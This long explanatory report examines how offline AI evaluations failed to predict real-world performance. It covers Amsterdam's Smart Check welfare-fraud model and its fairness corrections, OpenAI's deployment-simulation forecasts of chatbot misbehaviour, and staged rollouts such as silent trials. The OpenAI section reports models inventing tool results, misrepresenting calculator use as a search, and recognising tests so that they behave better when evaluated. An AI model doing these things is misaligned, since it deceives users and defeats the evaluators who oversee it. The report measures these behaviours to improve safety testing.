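Amsterdam chose to equalize the false positive share, which is the share of each group's members who are wrongly flagged. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so no group should bear more of that burden than another. It rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, because it saw this as a measure of the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable groups.

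In May 2022 the city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then re-investigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

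Lighthouse Reports published more detailed figures for the first model. The last two rows of the table follow from the others by arithmetic.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Implied share who were investigation-worthy | 47% | 60% |
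| Implied true positive rate | 44% | 59% |

By the first three metrics, the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse. By the false discovery rate, it treated Dutch applicants worse.

Lighthouse Reports does not say which dataset these figures describe. The implied base rates of 47% and 60% resemble the training data, so the figures may come from past investigations that the city held out for testing. But the ratio of the two false positive shares is 1.29, which matches the 30% difference Lighthouse Reports gives for the 2021–22 applications. The figures may therefore come from that test, if it used a selected sample with many problem cases. Either way, the table does not mean that the model would flag 53% of all non-Dutch applicants.

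Even if the model had fully met the city's standard, a gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants would have remained. By the base rates in the table, 53% of Dutch applicants and 40.3% of non-Dutch applicants have nothing wrong with their applications. If the false positive share were 15% in both groups, the model would wrongly flag 28% of these Dutch applicants (15/53) and 37% of these non-Dutch applicants (15/40.3).

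### Correcting the bias by reweighting

The city tried to remove the bias by giving some training cases more influence than others. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, explain the standard formula for this. A case from group *s* with outcome *c* gets the weight

w = P(s) × P(c) / P(s and c).

The numerator is how common such cases would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is how common they are in the data. Take 1,000 hypothetical past investigations, half of them of people with a Western nationality:

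| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |

After weighting, the outcome is equally common in both groups. The training data then gives less support for assigning high scores to characteristics that are more common among non-Western applicants. Amsterdam moved all four weights in the directions shown here.

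After the correction, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, the metric the city had chosen. The city also found in internal tests that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny.

Other gaps remained or grew. The city corrected only for nationality, so the model was still more likely to wrongly flag men. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially, as theory predicts when base rates differ. The model also became even more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that a model corrected for migration background could still discriminate against a subgroup, such as women with a migration background, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

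Simulations by Ionescu and colleagues show that reweighting can move errors from one group to another without changing overall accuracy. In one set, a minority made up 20% of the population, and 13.5% of its members had the condition, compared with 10% of the majority. Reweighting narrowed the gap between the groups in the share of cases missed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing about 82 more cases per 10,000 minority members.

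Missed cases cause harm in medicine, but in welfare screening a wrongful flag harms the applicant, so the harm from reweighting falls on the other group. If the city's records were accurate, reweighting would have shifted wrongful flags toward Western applicants, but if caseworkers had too often labelled non-Western applicants as worth investigating, it would have undone some of that bias. The simulations assumed accurate records, and Amsterdam's records alone could not show which was true.

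### The 2023 pilot

The pilot's results contradicted several claims that the city had made beforehand about the corrected model in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, which is a public list of algorithms that Dutch authorities use.

| Claim before the pilot | Result of the pilot |
|---|---|
| On almost all sensitive characteristics, the model treats groups more equally than current practice does | It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones |
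| It identifies investigation-worthy applications better than staff do | It did about as well as staff |
| It leads to fewer unnecessary examinations | It flagged more applications than caseworkers had |

The gaps by sex and nationality were the reverse of those in the first model. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a group the city had not checked. In late November 2023, after the model had scored nearly 1,600 applications, the official in charge of social affairs ended the project. The register now marks Smart Check as out of use, but its entry still listed the model's supposed advantages after an update in September 2025.

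The main accounts differ on what caseworkers did during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced their selection, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed each application alongside the model. According to the city's register entry, an enforcement employee checked every flagged application before a full investigation began, and other staff could still refer applications that the model had not flagged. If nobody made an independent selection from the same applications, the finding that the model did no better than caseworkers must rest on a comparison with an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

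The dates also differ. The register lists the pilot as running from April to July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city planned to start in March. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by Lighthouse Reports, dates the end of the project to the fall of 2024, which is probably an error for 2023 because the same page puts the end less than a year after the reporting began.

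### Why the pilot contradicted the tests

The change in base rate can explain why the model flagged so many people. If 7% of live applications warranted investigation and the first model's error rates for Dutch applicants still held, it would flag about 27% of applications, and only about 11% of those flags would be right. Lighthouse Reports points out that the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

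A lower base rate does not by itself explain why the nationality gap reversed. When nearly all applications are in order, the false positive share is almost the same as the false positive rate. In the earlier example, equal shares of 15% in the test data corresponded to false positive rates of 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants. If those rates had held in the pilot, and problem applications had been about equally rare in both groups, the model would have wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often.

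The error rates themselves must therefore have changed, unless the base rates differed greatly between the groups or the reversal was due to chance. Selection bias is one possible reason, because the training data covered only people the city had investigated. Caseworkers had probably never questioned the paperwork of most live applicants, and the model's error rate could be different for them. Caseworkers also selected people for investigation differently by sex and nationality, so the change in error rate could be larger for some groups than for others.

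Another possible reason is that the label was subjective. If the staff who checked flags in the pilot were stricter about what deserved an investigation than the staff who labelled the test data, they would have counted more flags as mistakes, even if the model had not changed. This could reverse a gap between groups if the difference in strictness was larger for Dutch applicants. The published results are not enough to separate this effect from a real change in the model's accuracy.

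Chance could also explain part of the result. Lighthouse Reports obtained counts by group from the city, but its written account gives only the relative difference between women and men. The precision of that difference depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. The table assumes 800 men and 800 women.

| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | 95% confidence interval for the ratio |
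|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.2% | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| 20% | 24.4% | 1.01 to 1.47 |
| 30% | 36.6% | 1.06 to 1.40 |

The 22% gap would be hard to dismiss as chance only if the model wrongly flagged at least about 18% of the men. Lighthouse Reports also compared groups by age, citizenship and parenthood, and with that many comparisons, a gap could easily appear somewhere by chance. It found that the bias had reversed for most of the groups it compared, which would be less likely by chance, but the groups overlap, so they are not independent evidence.

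Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. At the pilot's pace, a year would have brought in at least 4,800 applications. Even with the lowest rates in the table, the confidence interval for a 22% gap would then have been about 1.04 to 1.43, which excludes 1, the ratio for no gap.

The offline results also could not be reproduced exactly. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran Lighthouse Reports' code itself and returned totals. When the city repeated parts of its own analysis, it could not recreate its original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the corrected model also differed somewhat from those in its published bias report, though Lighthouse Reports considers the results substantively the same.

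### Caseworkers as the baseline

Amsterdam measured the bias of the caseworkers its model would replace, which few organizations do. It found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The first model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants, and its bias was larger overall. In the pilot, the corrected model was more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants, as the caseworkers were.

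Ending the project therefore left caseworkers' bias in place. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that the city had in effect chosen to return to a biased process. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter to the city's audit office, the mayor and aldermen agreed that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

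In a fair comparison, the model and the caseworkers would select from the same applications, and someone else would judge the results. If the caseworkers' colleagues decide which flags were justified, any bias the staff share will affect the standard the city uses to judge both the model and the caseworkers.

Smart Check would not have satisfied the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others who advise the city, even if it had done better than caseworkers. The city first presented Smart Check to the council in the fall of 2021, then used fewer inputs and excluded age in response to the council's feedback. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It considered an algorithm that screened everyone disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Anke van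 der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory too.

The council objected to the city screening applicants this way at all, and no fairness metric could have answered that objection. The city's research website, Open Research Amsterdam, later listed Smart Check among its examples of citizen participation. *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* credits the council with "valuable input" but omits the council's call to stop.

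### Did the tests fail, or did staged testing work?

Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) emphasizes that the model passed its tests after some adjustments and then disproportionately flagged certain groups in real use. The tests failed to predict the number of flags, the quality of detection and the direction of the bias. The city had gone well beyond a standard benchmark by using its own data, comparing several groups, consulting outside experts and having staff re-investigate flagged applications.

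The city's defenders can argue that the process as a whole worked, because the first round of testing found a bias before the model affected anyone, and the pilot found further problems after nearly 1,600 applications, before any permanent adoption. By the city's estimate, the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte.

The offline tests found a real problem in the first model but could not establish that the corrected model was ready for use. The pilot limited the harm, but it did so by exposing real applicants to wrongful flags, as the Participation Council had feared. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts argues that discrimination can only really be established once it has happened. Amsterdam's first test is a partial counterexample, because it revealed bias in decisions that affected no one.

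### What a collection of failures can show

Amsterdam is a single case, but Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) collect 28 cases from education, healthcare, software engineering and law in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*. They argue that good benchmark results often don't translate into real usefulness, and they identify three types of failure.

In "proxy displacement", evaluators measure something convenient instead of what matters. For example, developers often score coding assistants on whether their code passes a set of tests, yet nearly 40% of the solutions in one study had security vulnerabilities. Another example is the health algorithm that used medical costs as a stand-in for medical need.

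"Temporal collapse" occurs when evaluators mistake how well people perform with AI for lasting ability. A student may finish more exercises with a chatbot's help but be unable to solve similar problems alone a month later. "Distributional concealment" means that a good average hides bad results for some groups or places. The tenant-screening score SafeRent, for example, obscured disparities by race and by whether applicants had housing vouchers.

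Smart Check does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The city tested for the harm it cared about and reported results by group, but the results changed when it ran the model on live applicants. Mondal and Bhardwaj count failures in unfamiliar settings as distributional concealment, but the cause of the change in Amsterdam is uncertain.

The collection is also uneven. The paper is about generative AI, but it includes older prediction tools such as COMPAS and the Epic sepsis model. Its figure for coding assistants measures flaws in generated code, not damage from software in use. Mondal and Bhardwaj also write that the sepsis model wrongly alerted on 18% of patients. In the original study, 18% of hospitalizations had an alert of any kind, and 16% had a wrong one.

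A list of failures cannot show how often benchmarks mislead without the number of systems that scored well and then worked. The 28 failures would be 70% of 40 deployments with good scores, but only 0.7% of 4,000. Even with a 70% failure rate among high-scoring systems, the benchmark could still be useful, because systems with poor scores might fail 95% of the time. Developers rarely release those low-scoring systems, so their failure rate is hard to observe.

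Mondal and Bhardwaj call the gap between benchmarks and usefulness systematic, but their cases support only the claim that it recurs in several fields. There are also successes, such as Epic's model for deteriorating patients, which performed at other hospitals almost exactly as the company had reported. The cases do support the paper's narrower conclusion that a good benchmark score is not sufficient evidence of usefulness, because one clear counterexample is enough to establish that.

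Smart Check is less affected by this kind of selection. Lighthouse Reports requested the city's documents in January 2023, before the pilot, so the pilot's failure did not influence its choice of case. A collection of deployments chosen before anyone knew the results could show how often offline tests mislead.

Mondal and Bhardwaj propose that evaluators measure a system's usefulness as the change in what people can achieve:

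U = C(after) − C(before),

where C is a set of measures of a person's ability to reach a goal. The starting point can be the person's ability before using the system, which shows lasting change, or their ability without it at the same moment, which shows immediate help. Mondal and Bhardwaj illustrate the method with an invented company and have not yet tested it on a real deployment. In Amsterdam, it would have meant measuring whether applicants got the right benefits on time and stayed out of debt. The city had given the prevention of debt as a reason for building Smart Check, but the published pilot results cover only whom the model flagged and how often it was right.

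## Forecasts of chatbot misbehaviour checked against production traffic

A developer with a chatbot already in use can test the next version on real conversations, much as Amsterdam tested Smart Check on past applications. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, did this for several models, then compared its forecasts of misbehaviour with production traffic, the conversations users had with each model after its release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls the method deployment simulation.

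### How deployment simulation works

The researchers start with a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model. For each message, they delete the current model's reply and everything after it, and the candidate model writes a new reply. Software then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that aren't on the researchers' list, and the researchers add any important ones.

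Next, another language model grades every reply against each category on the list. If it flags 20 of 100,000 replies for harassment, the researchers forecast that 0.02% of the new model's replies will contain harassment. They freeze the grading instructions and the forecasts. After release, they grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the observed rates with the forecasts.

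Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content that OpenAI prohibits, such as harassment, extremist propaganda and replies that reinforce delusions. The other nine mostly concern misleading behaviour, such as inventing the results of a web search or claiming to have finished a task.

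The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, but the researchers fixed those for GPT-5.4 before seeing the results. They registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on April 20, the day before they first looked at the production results. The second set contained the main forecasts, so OpenAI did not have these when it released GPT-5.4.

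The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumes that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. The other uses deliberately difficult prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI reports how often new models fail these prompts in its system cards, the safety documents that it publishes with each release. To turn the failures into a forecast, the researchers fitted a line for each category,

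log(production rate) = α × log(share of difficult prompts failed) + β,

using the results of the three earlier models. They could do this for only nine categories, all of them kinds of prohibited content.

### Forecasting whether misbehavior will rise or fall

Both methods could forecast the direction of change in 27 cases, one for each of nine categories at each of three model changes. The table shows how often each method was right.

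| Change in the production rate | Simulation | Difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times (13 cases) | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller (14 cases) | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |

Across all 20 categories, simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes by a factor of at least 1.5. Neither method did much better than chance on smaller changes, which matter less and may partly be noise.

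The difficult prompts did badly partly because of one category, extremism. Every model passed all the extremism prompts, so those prompts could not show any of the three large changes in extremist content. Excluding extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10.

Another weakness is that the difficult prompts come from the failures of earlier models. GPT-5.4 passed every prompt about non-violent crime, so the forecast was 0.7 violations per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 11.4, close to the simulation's forecast of 12.0. A model can handle all the known problem cases and still fail in ordinary conversations that the prompts don't cover. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes error rates on these prompts as "not representative of average production traffic". The prompts remain useful for checking how a model behaves in rare, dangerous situations.

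The 92% figure covers only changes that turned out to be large, which a developer cannot know beforehand. It is more useful to know how far to trust a forecast of a large change. In the published figures for the nine categories, the simulated rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases. The real rate moved in the same direction in 10 of them, and in 7 of those 10 it also changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

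### Why a high correlation came with a null result

Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three models, the logarithms of the predicted and realized rates had a correlation of 0.91. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be about 7 or 15. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did not score better on average than assuming that nothing would change (p = 0.66). The table lists some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

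| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The correlation is high mainly because some behaviors are far more common than others. GPT-5.4 presented invented facts as true about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content. Any forecast that gives common behaviors high rates and rare ones low rates will correlate strongly with the results. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates, and both are off by a median factor of about 1.5. A constant bias also doesn't lower the correlation, so forecasts that were all exactly half the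 true rate would have a correlation of 1.

The comparison with the old rates used a stricter score, the negative log-likelihood. If *p* is the forecast and *k* the realized share of replies, the loss per reply is

loss = −[k × log(p) + (1 − k) × log(1 − p)],

and a lower loss is better. The loss is smallest when the forecast is exactly right, and errors about common behaviors cost more. The simulation underestimated invented facts 2.5-fold and extremism 3.5-fold, but the error on invented facts added about 40 times as much to the loss.

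The average therefore depended on a few categories. The simulation did much better than the old rates on misstated tool results, which tripled as it had forecast, but much worse on invented facts and calculator hacking. Without invented facts, the average would have favored the simulation, so the null result is weak evidence that the two methods are equally good. The score also does not account for severity, although an extremist reply may do more harm than an invented fact.

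The simulation had a lower loss than the old rates in 11 of 20 categories. Measured by error as a multiple of the true rate, it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Old rates are hard to beat when little changes, but a developer can't use them to predict that a new model will be worse.

### The largest error and where it came from

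Calculator hacking is when a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. It first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated search on a simulation of that release and found the behavior, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied a large fall, but the rate tripled.

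A forecast can fail because users' conversations have changed since the sample or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. To separate the two, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The total error is then

actual / forecast = (actual / simulated on new conversations) × (simulated on new conversations / simulated on old conversations).

The first factor measures the effect of the environment, and the second measures the effect of the change in conversations. The two can cancel out and make the forecast right by accident, for example if the environment halves the simulated rate and the old conversations double it.

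The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from that used to serve users. They have since corrected this. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the median error from the environment is down to a factor of 1.2, but that figure covers only prohibited content, and the 21-fold error involved a tool.

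Tools are hard to simulate because their responses depend on things outside the conversation, such as files and websites, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They then showed a language-model judge a real and a simulated continuation of the same session. At first, the judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

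It is encouraging that changes in conversations added little error to the forecasts, but each of these models followed the last within months, and people used them in similar ways. A product with new abilities could attract requests that are rare in the old conversations.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness means a model recognizes that someone is testing it. If the model then behaves better than it would with real users, the test underestimates how often it will misbehave. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation was real or a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying, for remarks about being in an alignment test and for any reasoning about how people might grade or monitor it.

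| | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy says it is a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

Traditional tests were easy to recognize, often because they looked like exam questions or included a request for a file called solution.py. The first row shows that the model can distinguish tests from real conversations when asked, but doesn't show that it considers the question while working. The other two rows count only what the model writes down. The results support the claim that simulated conversations resemble real ones, but they do not show how much evaluation awareness changed the misbehavior rates.

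The advantage may shrink as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation using 54,218 of the company's internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original sessions was 0.76%, though these came from a mixture of models. GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehavior 34 times, and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. The difference remained when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, but this exclusion could not remove cases in which a model recognized the test without writing it down.

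### Public conversations instead of private ones

Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's production traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The people in these conversations used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free and agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues had the newer models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of the conversations.

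The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent production data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To detect misleading behavior, the graders used the model's chain of thought, which outsiders usually cannot read. Without it, the average error for those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

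Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The correlation between WildChat rates and production rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could mean anything from about 1 to 110. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most related to tools and multi-step tasks, which are rare in WildChat. However, a few near-zero rates can inflate such a ratio.

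Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often GPT-5.4 found anything wrong with their replies to WildChat prompts. For 11 of the models, they could compare this ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misbehavior. The correlation was 0.97, but the researchers had no production data from the other companies, so this does not show that either ranking predicts behavior in use. They suggest that both tests may mostly measure general quality, which BBQ accuracy also seems to measure in part.

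### What the forecasts leave out

The study excludes temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attachments, users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and products that other companies build on those models. Both the forecasts and the production rates leave out this traffic, so their agreement is weak evidence that the forecasts would hold for it. People may prefer temporary chats for sensitive subjects, where some kinds of misbehavior could be more common.

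The simulation also produces only one reply, so it misses how that reply would affect the user's next message, as open-loop driving tests miss the effects of steering. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments, but harms such as emotional dependence can build up over many exchanges. GPT-5.4 encouraged unhealthy dependence three times as often as forecast, though the study doesn't show whether simulating only one reply was the reason. The method needs conversations with an earlier version of the chatbot, so a company launching its first would have to use conversations from someone else's.

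The method also does not adequately cover rare, severe harms. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. By the 3/n rule, even a million simulated replies without a failure would exclude only failure rates above about 3 in a million.

The same grader labels simulated and real replies, so its mistakes can make both rates wrong by the same amount and leave the forecast looking accurate. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless replies, that would add 10 per 100,000 to the measured rate, which is more than the total measured for several categories. The rates also count every reply that breaks a rule, regardless of its effect on the reader.

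OpenAI tested its own models with its own data and graders, and outsiders cannot repeat the main analysis. After seeing the results, the researchers corrected and disclosed two mistakes that had favored their method, an error in the difficult-prompt forecasts and a mistyped production rate. The corrections raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047 for the comparison with difficult prompts and from 0.20 to 0.66 for the comparison with old rates. OpenAI has since put simulated forecasts in its system cards. It could not fairly check those for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much, so developers need to keep the old measurement procedure running if they want to check old forecasts.

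### No category for unequal treatment

None of the 20 categories covers differences in how a model treats demographic groups. The closest, hate, covers abusive, demeaning or violent content about protected groups. A chatbot could produce none of this and still advise women to ask for lower salaries than equally qualified men. Detecting that unfairness requires comparing replies across conversations, but the grader reads one conversation at a time, and each reply might look reasonable on its own.

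Williams and colleagues did not test BBQ, name-swapping or any other fairness benchmark as a predictor, and they did not report misbehavior rates by user group. Their study therefore provides no evidence about whether fairness benchmarks predict unfair treatment in use. Its success in forecasting harassment or invented facts is no reason to expect the same for fairness, especially since fairness was much less predictable than overall performance when researchers tested chest X-ray models at new hospitals.

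Developers could adapt the method by running name-swapping tests on real conversations, but checking the forecast would be harder. Each user sends only one version of a message, so production traffic contains no matched pairs. Removing identifying details to protect users' privacy may also remove the names the test needs.

The alternative is to compare rates between groups of users, which requires knowing which group each user belongs to and much larger samples. Suppose a developer grades 200,000 replies, 20,000 of them to members of one group, and the misbehavior rate for everyone else is 50 per 100,000. If the group's rate were one and a half times as high, the grader would flag about 15 replies to its members instead of 10. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates would run from about 0.9 to 2.6, so the developer could not rule out equal rates.

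## Silent trials, pilots and monitoring: what each adds

An organization that has only offline scores can learn more by introducing a system in stages. The table lists the usual tests in order. Each one after the silent trial exposes more people to the system's mistakes.

| Test | What happens | Who bears the risk | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation on local data | The model runs on the organization's own past cases | Nobody, apart from risks to privacy | Whether accuracy holds for local people and records | Whether live data look the same, and how staff will respond |
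| Silent trial | The model runs on live cases, but the people who decide cannot see its outputs | Nobody, apart from risks to privacy | Accuracy on live data, missing inputs, delays, number of alerts | Effects on decisions and outcomes |
| Pilot with human review | A few staff see the outputs and check each one before acting | People whose cases are in the pilot | Whether staff understand, follow or override the outputs | Rare harms and effects on outcomes |
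| Randomized or stepped rollout | Chance decides which people or sites get the system first | Everyone at the sites that have it | Whether outcomes are better or worse than under current practice | Later changes and other settings |
| Monitoring | Staff track the system in routine use | Everyone it affects | Whether inputs, error rates or usage have changed | What would have happened without the system |

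Engineers outside medicine follow a similar sequence. For AI that controls communication networks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends shadow mode, another name for a silent trial, followed by a canary deployment, in which the new system handles a small share of real traffic. Engineers release the system fully only after they have tested monitoring and rollback, the procedure for returning to the old system.

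### Validation on local data

Local validation needs the fewest resources of these tests, and it is usually still necessary when published benchmarks exist. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision. They looked for benchmarks that had realistic public-sector tasks that depend on one another, like the steps in a real procedure, and that reported both cost and fairness. None met all the criteria. Only 1.9% of the papers reported a fairness metric, and 20.7% reported cost.

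The language model may have missed some relevant benchmarks. In a sample that people also labelled, it identified public-sector tasks in 15% of papers, while the human labellers identified them in 24%. The rates for fairness were both about 9%, so the finding that few benchmarks report fairness is more reliable.

The past cases used to test a model have to match how it will be used as well as where. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) discusses a model that detects structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A hospital knows the right answer only for patients who also had an ultrasound scan of the heart, which costs about 20 times as much as an ECG. Those patients' records are suitable for testing a model that doctors will use only for patients already due for a scan. If the hospital wants to screen everyone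 who has an ECG, the disease will probably be rarer and a larger share of the model's flags will be wrong.

### Silent trials

A silent trial can reveal problems that don't show up in old records. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists several, including inputs that arrive late or not at all and more alerts than staff can handle.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model at a children's hospital in Toronto to see how well it could predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-out images from the original data, but 0.50, no better than guessing, on 523 new sets of kidney images from August to December 2020. At the chosen cut-off, the model flagged every kidney in the new images.

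The new patients were younger, and the blocked kidneys were more often on the right, but adjusting for age and side raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The team had trained the model on JPEGs, and the new images were PNGs. Converting them to JPEGs raised the AUROC to about 0.85. The team then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial, in which the AUROC was 0.91. Joshi and colleagues point out that comparing the old and new data beforehand could have saved time.

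The second trial also shows how little we can learn from a small group. The model caught all six blocked kidneys in girls, but a model that missed 39% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of catching all six.

The model's mistakes cannot harm anyone during a silent trial, but if it correctly flags a dangerous condition that staff have missed, somebody has to decide whether to tell them. The team should agree beforehand who may look at the outputs and when those people should intervene.

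Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues that found wide variation in how researchers run silent trials and no formal guidelines for them. Some trials used measures with no clinical value, and others gave no details of how the model performed in the clinic. *STEP* (2026), which presents software for running silent trials in pathology, cites what appears to be the same review, which found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

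Silent running, or shadow mode, is also useful for updates. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment with upgrades to embodied agents, such as robots. Isolated tests revealed 60% of the detected faults, and shadow mode revealed the other 40%. Isolated tests never revealed unstable behavior when the system retried an action, because that type of fault appeared only under live timing.

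### Chest X-rays in Greater Manchester

Seven hospital organizations in Greater Manchester used a silent trial to configure a commercial system before switching it on. The system looks for up to 124 findings in a chest X-ray, such as a mass or fluid around the lungs, and moves X-rays with certain findings up the radiologists' queue. None of the findings is "cancer", so each hospital has to choose which ones count as urgent.

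Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran the system in shadow mode on 13,802 X-rays that family doctors had requested in June and July 2024. Two months was too short to learn which patients had cancer, so the researchers also ran it on X-rays of 1,282 past patients with confirmed lung cancer. They compared three sets of findings:

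| | 18 findings at least five times as common in the cancer patients | All 41 findings initially rated high priority | 32 findings that clinicians chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cancers flagged | 90.8% | 97.3% | 95.9% |
| Live X-rays flagged | 10.8% | 37.9% | 21.6% |
| Flagged X-rays per cancer found (estimate) | 12 | 39 | 23 |

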